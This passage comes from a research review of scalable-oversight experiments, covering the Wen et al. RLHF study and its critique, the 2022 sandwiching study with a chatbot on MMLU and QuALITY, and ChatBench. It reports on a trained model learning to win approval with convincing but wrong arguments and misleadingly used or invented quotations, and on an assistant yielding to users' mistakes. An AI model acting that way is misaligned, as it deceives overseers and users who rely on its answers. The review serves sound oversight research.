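| Trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |

With the general reward model, the model's own accuracy was about 52% before training and about 50% afterwards, which is roughly chance on questions with two options. The evaluators were therefore supervising a model that was mostly guessing, and training made its arguments for those guesses more convincing.

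Before RLHF, the evaluators were right on about 57% to 59% of questions, or 14% to 18% after correction for chance. The speed validation annotators reached 31% after the same correction, with 45 seconds and no model. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people and the evaluators always faced the best distractor. Still, there is no sign that three minutes and an argument made the evaluators more accurate than a quick search would have.

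Evaluators also made errors by failing to accept correct answers. Wen and colleagues counted a rating of 50% as a rejection, so an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong. If about half of the trained model's answers were correct, an error rate of 58.5% implies that evaluators failed to accept roughly half of the correct ones.

The clearest result is the 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers that people accepted with the first reward model. It is based on only about 100 questions, so the 95% interval is roughly 11 to 38 points. The overall error rates are less certain, because training had changed whether the model was right on only 50 of the 250 questions, and Wen and colleagues had to reweight the results to represent the full set.

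Evaluators' comments suggest how the trained model misled them. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose the alien race and quoted fragments of the story, including a line about coming from beyond the stars. The evaluator wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. The untrained model had also quoted the story to support the wrong answer, but its quotations were not convincing. Searching the text could have exposed the evidence that the trained model invented in other cases, but not genuine quotations used misleadingly.

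It is unclear how much the time limit contributed to the higher error rate after RLHF, because every evaluator had the same three minutes and there was no untimed group for comparison. Evaluators used the full three minutes on average both before and after RLHF, so the increase in errors does not reflect less effort.

### Objections and a partial replication

The strongest criticism concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two answers, without the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories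 with the originals, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened versions as lacking enough information to answer the question.

A model in this position cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model also gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

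They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose during training, from 49% to 72%. This suggests that RLHF can teach a model to answer correctly when the reward depends on something the model can get right. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people much less often.

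Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs counts against this. When they used the new model and prompts with the old shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt must explain part of the difference. They also tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody yet knows whether people with three minutes would accept more of the improved model's remaining wrong answers, which is the result that matters most for oversight.

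Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters cannot read a long article for every answer they judge. This is true of some rating work, but their paper had presented the training as standard RLHF and did not mention that the reward model wasn't given the article. Their own evaluators had access to it for three minutes.

The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to mislead readers who are short of time, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Wen and colleagues also found the effect in programming, where evaluators had ten minutes per program and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Missing information was less of a problem there, with about 35% of the prompts cut short, but a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

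### Limits on a model's reasoning

Researchers can limit a model's time too, usually by capping the number of tokens it may write before it answers. This restricts how long the model can reason, but unlike a time limit on human readers, it doesn't restrict how much the model can read, because the model receives the whole text at once.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, varied the cap on ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The table shows the two models for which they could confirm that reasoning was really off in the first condition. (Claude answered fewer of the questions, so its scores are not comparable with GPT-5.4's.)

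| Model | No reasoning | Up to 1,024 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 70.2% |

For GPT-5.4, nearly all of the benefit came from being able to reason at all. Raising the cap eightfold added at most 2.1 points for any of the four models Preet and colleagues compared, mainly because the models rarely needed a higher cap. With the higher cap, they used 7% to 20% of their allowance on average, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators used all of theirs.

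A tight cap on reasoning tokens can make a model less accurate than it is without reasoning. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a model scored 68.9% without reasoning on MMMU, a test with questions about images. It scored 61.6% with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens and 76.0% with up to 16,000. The score probably fell at the lowest cap because the model was often stopped before it reached an answer.

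Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Budget Internalization*. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on GPQA Diamond with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, and 96% of its responses hit the cap. Making the model answer at that point from its reasoning so far raised accuracy by 56 points. Blind guessing could have added only about 25, so the unfinished reasoning already contained much of what the model needed. The last five seconds of speed validation similarly get a choice from an annotator who has run out of time to search.

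Giving a model more time does not always fix the problems caused by a time limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the model on mathematics problems with a 4,000-token cap. It learned to give shorter answers and did better on GPQA Diamond under a tight limit, but it scored 9 points below the version without this training when both had 64,000 tokens available. Making it continue reasoning recovered less than 3 of those points.

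Although a time limit weakens a capable reader, a cap is a poor way to weaken a strong model for a sandwiching experiment. A generous cap barely lowers the score, and a tight one mostly produces missing answers, which any supervisor would notice. Turning reasoning off or forcing an early answer is more useful because the model then makes mistakes that a person has to detect. Researchers have to measure the effect for each model, since turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5.4's score by almost 13 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.

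## The 2022 experiment: people and a chatbot answer MMLU and QuALITY

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers with the help of an AI assistant that was often wrong. They used questions from MMLU and time-limited questions from QuALITY. On both tests, people who could chat with the assistant scored higher than either people or the assistant working alone.

People may have achieved this result by questioning the assistant and catching its mistakes, which is the skill that oversight needs. Or they may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest, which takes no skill at judging a model.

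### A fixed model and an answer key

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the full sandwiching design in two ways.

The researchers kept the model fixed during the experiment. Participants could question the assistant but not train it, and the outcome was the answers that participants themselves submitted. A developer who wanted a better model would probably then train it on those answers, but the experiment did not test how well that would work. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because they show that training on people's judgements can teach a model to make errors that people miss.

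The researchers also used the answer key in place of experts. This limits the experiment to clear questions with fixed options, which they call a relatively unrealistic setting. The upper limits in this sandwiching experiment are the published expert scores of 90% for MMLU, which is partly guesswork, and 93.5% for QuALITY.

### How the experiment worked

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task for doing too well alone, so the published scores cover four people on each task.

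Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could not search the web in either condition. For every question they chose one of the four options and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. The interface then showed them the correct answer.

On MMLU, participants had no time limit and began with an empty chat. The assistant did not automatically receive the question, so they had to decide what to ask it. On QuALITY, the chat opened with the full story, and participants had five minutes, though the story would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. When time ran out, the interface submitted whichever option they had selected. According to the instructions, the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if participants simply asked it for the answer, and the aim was to reach 80% or 90%.

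Participants could also reset the conversation, which cleared the assistant's memory but left the earlier messages on their screen. The assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake often affected the rest of the conversation. After a reset, a participant could ask the same question again and see whether the answer changed.

Bowman and colleagues measured the assistant's own accuracy on the full validation sets, a separate part of each benchmark, using letter scoring and three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the question and its options, and the second added five MMLU questions with their answers. For the third, the assistant wrote 20 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, the reward model from its RLHF training picked the best one, and the assistant used it to choose an answer.

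### Scores, votes and confidence

The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A lower calibration error is better.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Assistant, simple prompt | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
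| Assistant, five examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Assistant, best of 20 reasonings | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People with assistant | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| People with assistant, group vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |

The assistant's help raised people's scores from 43% to 67% on MMLU and from 31% to 69% on QuALITY, after correction for chance. Before correction, people using the assistant beat the assistant's own best score by about 10 points on each task. All eight participants scored above 71%, so the averages do not depend on one or two unusually good people.

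The unaided QuALITY score of 48.6% is surprisingly low. Pang and colleagues' annotators scored 48.2% after 45 seconds with the text, so five minutes seem to have brought almost no improvement. The two groups are not quite comparable, because Pang's annotators had strong incentives to be right and the 48.6% excludes the best reader. But the small difference suggests that the participants made poor use of their time alone, which leaves more room for an assistant to help.

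The group vote combines the four participants' answers and gives more weight to confident ones. Each participant's stated confidence counts as the probability of the option they chose, and the rest is split equally among the other three options. An option's score is the product of the four participants' probabilities for it. Suppose that, on the planet item, one person chooses Venus with 80% confidence, two choose Mercury with 42% confidence each, and the fourth guesses, giving each option 25%. Venus scores 0.80 × 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.25 = 0.007 and Mercury scores 0.067 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.003, so Venus wins even though more people chose Mercury.

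On MMLU, voting added almost 9 points when people worked alone but less than 3 when they had the assistant. This could be because people who work alone know different things and can correct one another, whereas people who rely on the same assistant tend to repeat its errors. On QuALITY, voting added 1 point when people worked alone and 9 when they had the assistant. Participants apparently got different information from the assistant or the story. Each vote covers only 100 questions, so these differences are suggestive at best.

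The assistant also made people more confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. People went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, which made their calibration worse. On QuALITY, people working alone were underconfident. With the assistant, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, almost matching their accuracy of 77%, so their calibration improved.

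High confidence was a poor sign that an answer was right. With the assistant, the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY it reached the maximum on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were correct. About 16 of the group's 22 errors on MMLU, and 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, were made with maximum confidence. The maximum-confidence answers were correct barely more often than the group's answers overall.

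The voting rule probably contributes to this, because multiplying probabilities treats the four participants as independent sources. If four people each choose the same option with 60% confidence and the products are rescaled to sum to 1, the group's confidence is above 99%. That would be too high if the people shared even a little knowledge, and these four had all talked to the same assistant. Some of the confident errors on MMLU may also be errors in the answer key.

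### How participants questioned the assistant

Bowman and colleagues asked participants for notes on what worked. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and specific facts before mentioning the question itself. One said this kept a wrong answer from priming them. Others looked for inconsistencies by turning each option into a separate true-or-false question and resetting the chat after each one.

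Participants also found that the assistant readily accepted corrections. This helped when they had spotted a real mistake, but the assistant could just as easily go along with a participant's misunderstanding.

One MMLU transcript shows several of these methods together. The question was what to call a deed provision that limits buyers of farmland to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. The participant had the assistant define three of the four options and asked which of them would cover such a restriction. After a reset, the participant gave it the whole question. The assistant correctly answered "negative covenant" both times. In another transcript, about the sociologist Max Weber, the participant asked the question three times, adding the options on the third attempt, and chose the assistant's pick.

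On QuALITY, participants mostly used the assistant to find passages, asking for quotations and then searching the story to check them. When the assistant paraphrased, they could often search for an unusual term in its reply, such as "radium gun". The assistant was more useful on questions of fact than on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details. Time also limited how much people could check. Conversations averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets, compared with 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets on MMLU.

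In one QuALITY conversation, the participant did more than defer to the assistant and never asked it to choose an answer. The question was how the number of instructions to the public in US presidents' inaugural addresses had changed over time. The participant asked for quotations about these instructions, then about an early address and a recent one, and worked out from the replies that the instructions had become more common. In another conversation, the assistant supported its answer with a quotation that did not contain that answer, and the participant still found the right option by asking about details of the other options. Bowman and colleagues selected these four transcripts at random, two for each task, but four are too few to show how common each approach was.

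Careful questioning could also fail. One MMLU question asks which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant asked the assistant whether it was laissez-faire and, after a reset, whether it was authoritarian. The assistant said no to both and claimed that groups with democratic or participative leaders had worked hardest. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the answer key lists authoritarian. Resets can reveal uncertainty when the assistant's answers vary, but they can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time.

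### How firm the result is

Each condition has 400 answers, from four people answering each of 100 questions. These would count as 100 observations if the four always agreed, and as 400 if their answers were fully independent. Using the formula from the first section, the standard error of the 75.4% on MMLU is therefore roughly between 2.2 and 4.3 points. The intervals below use the larger standard error to be cautious, and treat the assistant's own scores as exact because those scores are based on many more questions.

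| Comparison | Difference (points) | Cautious 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, people with assistant and people alone | 18.2 | 5 to 31 |
| MMLU, people with assistant and best assistant score | 9.8 | 1 to 18 |
| QuALITY, people with assistant and people alone | 28.2 | 15 to 41 |
| QuALITY, people with assistant and best assistant score | 9.9 | 2 to 18 |

The assistant very probably helped, but it could have added as little as 5 points to the participants' MMLU scores. Their advantage over the assistant's best score is less certain. If the 100 questions they answered happened to be a little easier than average, that would raise all four participants' scores together and account for much of the advantage. Scoring the assistant on the same 100 questions would have made this comparison more precise.

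The advantage also depends on how well the assistant was prompted. The assistant scored more than 8 points higher on MMLU with the best prompt than with the simplest one. Bowman and colleagues thought it could improve further, because participants could get it to argue for the correct answer with fairly simple methods. A better prompt might have closed more of the gap without any human help.

The two excluded participants had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without the assistant, higher than the average person scored with it. Bowman and colleagues believed that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they could not rule out cheating. Leaving them out is reasonable in a sandwiching experiment, which needs people who know less than the model. However, it removes the people an assistant is least likely to help, which makes the assistant look more useful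 than it would be for an unselected group. If these two gained nothing from the assistant, including them would reduce the average gain from 18 to about 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY, so the exclusion can't explain the whole result.

Showing participants the correct answers was a more serious departure from real oversight, because it let them find out which methods worked and how far to trust the assistant. The hard part of sandwiching is deciding, without an answer key, that a method is reliable enough to use. Participants do not seem to have learned much from the feedback as they went on. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work with the assistant, and three of the eight did not improve. But they may have learned the most useful lessons within the first few questions.

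*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) later outlined a debate experiment with limited feedback, in which judges learn whether they were right only on questions from a training domain.

All participants worked with the assistant first and then alone. Bowman and colleagues point out that practice would raise the later, unaided scores and so make the assistant look less useful. Fatigue would lower those scores and make the assistant look more useful. Participants had already answered 100 questions by the time they worked alone, and they received no bonus for correct answers.

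The model in the experiment was also unreliable, but nobody had told it to argue for wrong answers. Participants saw only its answers to their questions, which may not have reflected all its knowledge. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so its training data probably included many examples of the task. Training data will not include many examples of the new kinds of work that people most need help supervising. Because of the confident errors, Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes decisions.

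### What selective deference would predict

The paper *Confirmation bias* suggests that much of the result on MMLU could be explained by people answering a question themselves when they know the answer and going with the assistant when they don't. A short calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows how high people would score if they did exactly this.

Suppose that a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and, when alone, guesses on the rest. This is the assumption behind the correction for chance, so k is the person's corrected accuracy. With an assistant whose accuracy is m, the person accepts its answer on the rest instead. If the assistant is as accurate on the questions the person doesn't know as on the others, then

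$$\text{accuracy together} = k + (1-k)\,m$$

On MMLU, k is 0.43 and m, the assistant's accuracy with the simple prompt, is 0.572. The predicted score for people using the assistant is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%, and they actually scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, k is 0.31 and m is 0.592, so the predicted score is 72%, while people actually scored 76.8%.

Selective deference could therefore produce the whole gain on MMLU even if people caught only the mistakes they could correct from their own knowledge. On QuALITY, it falls almost 5 points short of the gain. People checking quotations against the story could account for the difference, but its standard error is between 2.5 and 5 points, so it could also be chance.

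The close match on MMLU depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the chatbot's answers to people were of the same quality as its answers to the simple prompt. But participants asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some asked several times. If their questions worked as well as the researchers' best prompt, deference would predict 80.4% on MMLU, which is higher than people scored, and 77.3% on QuALITY, which would eliminate the shortfall there.

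The other assumption is that people and the assistant make independent errors. In practice they tend to find the same questions hard, so the assistant will be less accurate on the questions where people need it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on eight sets of questions, on topics including factual knowledge, reasoning and unsafe behaviour. They compared the most common answer among three people with a model's answer. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 would mean no overlap beyond chance.

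The calculation can include such a correlation. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and φ the correlation. The share of questions that the assistant gets right and the person gets wrong is then

$$m(1-p) - \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,m(1-m)}$$

With the MMLU figures, the person is wrong and the assistant is right on 24% of questions if φ is 0, but on only 14% if φ is 0.41. A person who doesn't know an answer guesses wrong three quarters of the time, so dividing the 14% by 0.75 gives the share of all questions that the person doesn't know and the assistant gets right, about 19%. Adding the 43% that the person knows gives a score of 62%.

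| Assumptions | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, independent errors | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Best prompt, independent errors | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Simple prompt, error correlation of 0.41 | 62% | 59% |
| Observed | 75.4% | 76.8% |

If people's and models' errors are correlated, selective deference predicts a much lower score than people achieved, so they would have had to contribute something more. A correlation of 0.41 is probably too high for a single benchmark, because Shi and colleagues combined easy and hard sets of questions, and both people and models do worse on the hard ones, which raises the correlation. The correct prediction for MMLU could be anywhere between the extremes in the table. Selective deference is a plausible explanation of the MMLU result, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

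The calculation is a less natural fit for QuALITY, where k stands for what a person can find in the story in five minutes without help. A participant who spends some of those minutes chatting with the assistant has less time to search, so they could contribute less than the formula assumes.

### What the transcripts add

*Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the transcripts from the 2022 experiment and includes unpublished data from a replication. The researchers counted how many messages participants sent before they answered correctly or incorrectly.

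| Data | Messages before a correct answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, each additional message was associated with a 7% decrease in the odds of a correct answer in the original data and a 15% decrease in the replication. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to answer correctly. On QuALITY, the reanalysis found no significant link between conversation length and accuracy in either dataset.

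Selective deference would produce the MMLU pattern if people who knew an answer sent few messages or none. The pattern also counts against the idea that questioning the assistant at length made people accurate. However, differences in question difficulty would produce the same pattern, because people are likely to ask more when a question is hard and the assistant's replies are confusing, and they are also more likely to get such a question wrong. Their extra messages might have helped, but not enough to make up for the difficulty. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly limiting how many messages people may send.

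Participants on MMLU sent about five messages per conversation on average, although someone who intends to accept the assistant's answer needs to send only one. They evidently tried to check what it told them rather than simply defer to it, whether or not this made them more accurate. The statistical tests in the reanalysis treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they come from four people and 100 questions, so the original MMLU difference is less certain than its p-value of 0.013 suggests. The replication makes the difference more credible.

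The existing data would allow a more direct test. If people defer selectively, they should still be right 43% of the time on MMLU questions that the assistant gets wrong, because they keep the answers they know and lose only their lucky guesses. A much higher figure would mean that talking to the assistant had helped them find answers that neither they nor the assistant could give at first.

### A shrinking advantage

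If selective deference does explain the MMLU result, people will add less as models improve. Under the simple formula, the gain over the assistant alone is

$$k + (1-k)\,m - m = k(1-m)$$

For the 2022 participants and assistant, this is 0.43 × 0.428, or about 18 points. With a model that scores 88% on MMLU, as GPT-4o did in 2024, the same people would add only 5 points. Even that assumes that the questions the stronger model gets wrong are no harder for people than other questions. *Confirmation bias* similarly argues that a stronger model will already know most of what its human supervisors know, so they have less to contribute.

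Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much people can still improve on a newer model's answers. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions that included GPQA Diamond and the HARD subset of QuALITY. On the QuALITY questions, the model scored 80.6% and the people's majority vote scored 61.1%. Xu and colleagues then used human and model confidence to choose between the two answers to each question. The best version of this method scored 69.3% across all the tests in this part of the study, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

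One reason for the tiny gain was that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The published accuracies imply that this share would have been about 12% if human and model errors had been independent within each test. The other reason was that confidence did not show which questions only the people had answered correctly. Choosing the right source every time would have added almost 9 points, but the method used added 0.4, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

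People in the 2022 experiment could decide for themselves when to trust the assistant, so they did not need a separate rule of this kind. Xu and colleagues tested something closer to such a rule on the questions where the model was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong.

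Shi and colleagues found that help could make people worse at correcting a model's errors. When people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with reasons for each, their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Google's Gemini split each task into parts and suggested answers to most of them, accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The help improved people's accuracy on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy changed by no more than 2 points.

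Selective deference would cause part of this drop, because people who accept a wrong answer give up the chance of a lucky guess. On four-option questions, the 2022 formula would predict a fall from 57% to 43%. Some participants may also have abandoned answers they would have got right alone. One task was to decide whether an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with help under one method and 84.9% under the other.

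## ChatBench: benchmark scores against results with real users

The 2022 experiment tested one model with four people per task, so it could not show how the results vary between models or subjects. For *ChatBench*, Chang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on MMLU questions. They found that a model's score on a question poorly predicts how accurately people answer it when using the model.

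### The experiment

The 396 questions had passed two checks for errors. They covered mathematics at three levels, Conceptual Physics, and Moral Scenarios, which asks whether people in short stories did something clearly wrong. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and registered their main analysis in advance. Participants earned $5 for about 25 minutes, plus 10 cents per correct answer.

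Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the answer-first condition, people tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, which shows how help changes the same person's answer to the same question. In the direct-to-AI condition, they had the chatbot from the start, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

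People had to send at least one message per question and could not copy and paste the question, but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. Chang and colleagues reasoned that someone with a question of their own usually has it in their head, with no text to paste.

They also gave each question to each model 50 times per scoring method. The table shows letter scoring with five examples and free-text scoring.

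| Model and subject | People alone | Model, letter | Model, free text | Together, direct | Together, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
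| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama, high school maths | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

The scores for people with a model have standard errors of 2 to 4 points in most subjects and 7 or 8 in college mathematics, which had only 38 questions.

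### How far the solo scores missed

On average, letter scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points, and free-text scores by 10. Most of the letter scores were too low. GPT-4o's letter score in college mathematics was only 8 points off, but this was probably luck. Letter scoring prevented the model from writing out its working, users often gave it an incomplete question, and these two handicaps happened to lower accuracy by similar amounts.

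Free-text scores were higher than GPT-4o's results with real users in every subject except Moral Scenarios. For Llama, they were close to the results with users in mathematics but far too low in Moral Scenarios, where people were much more accurate than the model.

GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in the free-text test, but by 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who first answered on their own. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's score fell from 85% alone to 75% with users, while Llama's rose from 61% alone to between 67% and 70% with users. In an earlier pilot with 100 people, accuracy did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. A developer who saw only the solo scores could therefore overestimate what users would gain from the larger model.

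A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. When the person was stronger, the combination usually beat both. Llama on Moral Scenarios in ChatBench is an exception, since people scored 79% alone and 72% to 74% with its help, although that drop could be chance.

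Solo scores were no better at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between free-text accuracy and accuracy with users was 0.45 in the direct condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Each question had only about seven human answers per model, and having so few answers adds noise that lowers the correlation. Chang and colleagues therefore simulated users who were exactly as accurate as the model on every question, with equally few answers, and got correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, so noise can explain only a small part of the shortfall. A prediction that also used people's accuracy without help reached a correlation of 0.63 in the direct condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition.

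Participants also scored lower than selective deference would predict. With the models' free-text scores as their accuracy, the formula from the previous section gives an average of 90% with GPT-4o and 76% with Llama. The 2022 participants came close to the formula's prediction on MMLU, but ChatBench participants using GPT-4o fell 15 points short. They would have scored 85% by giving the model every question in full and accepting its answer.

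The prediction would fall to 75% only if GPT-4o were right on about 59% of the questions that people didn't know. Correlated errors could explain part of that drop, but in the conversations people also often asked the model a different question from the one in the benchmark.

### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. They counted a conversation as mirroring the benchmark if the user's first real message closely reworded the question, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% of the conversations met this definition. The other 66% did not necessarily go badly, since a conversation in which the user rightly rejected a wrong answer also falls outside the definition.

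To see how users introduced errors, ChatBench looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text trials but that a user then got wrong. The table shows what the model told those users.

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (116 conversations) | 23% | 43% | 34% |

In most of these cases, then, the model had not given the user a correct answer to accept, often because the user had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that a mathematics problem needed. With the planet item, a user who types "which planet is the slowest?" could get the answer Neptune, which moves most slowly along its orbit. Neptune is one of the options, so the user would have no sign that the model had answered a different question.

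In 69% of these failures with GPT-4o and 58% with Llama, the user's first message did not closely reword the question. Chang and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but they do not give the same figure for successful conversations, where loose wording might be almost as common. The 43% of GPT-4o failures with no clear answer are stronger evidence, because the same model had answered those questions correctly 50 times out of 50 when it received the full text.

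The chatbots still helped far more often than they hurt. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, a person who scores 57% alone would rise to about 75%. Someone who scores above 84% alone would lose more right answers than they gained, though they would probably also be better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

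Most corrections seem to have come from the chatbot rather than from a second attempt. In a pilot, 63 of the 66 answers that people changed from wrong to right matched the chatbot's.

Users could also get a right answer from a model that usually failed alone. On questions that the model got right in fewer than 10% of its free-text trials, the model gave the correct answer in nearly half of the conversations that ended with the user answering correctly. In about a tenth, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and improved during the conversation. In the remaining successes, users chose the right option without getting it from the model, in some cases by a lucky guess among the four options.

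### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues tried to replace the human user with a model. Their simulator, another copy of GPT-4o, receives the MMLU question and writes a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or submits an answer choice.

The researchers fine-tuned the user simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer. The researchers then had the simulator hold ten conversations about each of the other 159 questions and compared its accuracy with that of real users.

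| Prediction of users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter score | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 points | 40 points |
| Free-text score | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulator, no fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulator, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Without fine-tuning, the simulator did not make real users' mistakes, so it reached perfect accuracy on many more questions than they did. Fine-tuning raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points.

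The gain over the free-text score was smaller, at 14 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama, and the free-text score needs no simulator or human data. With about 130 usable questions per model, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test questions also came from the same five subjects and the same group of users as the training data, so the simulator might do worse on a new subject or a new chatbot.

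### What limits the results

Chang and colleagues assigned the questions, and participants may have tried less hard than people who want to know the answer. The 10-cent bonus was meant to make up for this, but in the pilots it was associated with a rise in accuracy of only 3 points. Three of the five subjects are mathematics, where a missing detail can make a problem unsolvable, and participants were more likely to leave out details because they were not allowed to paste the question. A student with a worksheet on screen would paste it, so the free-text score is a better guide to that student's results.

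Both models date from 2024. A newer model might ask for the missing number or guess what the user meant, which would narrow the gap. It would also score higher alone, so its score could fall further when the user's question is incomplete.

Even an exact copy of a benchmark question may get a worse answer in a consumer chatbot than in a benchmark run. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the programming interfaces that evaluators use. Accuracy on nine benchmarks, including MMLU, was 3.4 points lower on average through the websites. The companies do not reveal which model version answers on a website, so some of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models.

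### A trial of medical decisions

A medical experiment found the largest gaps between solo and assisted accuracy. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

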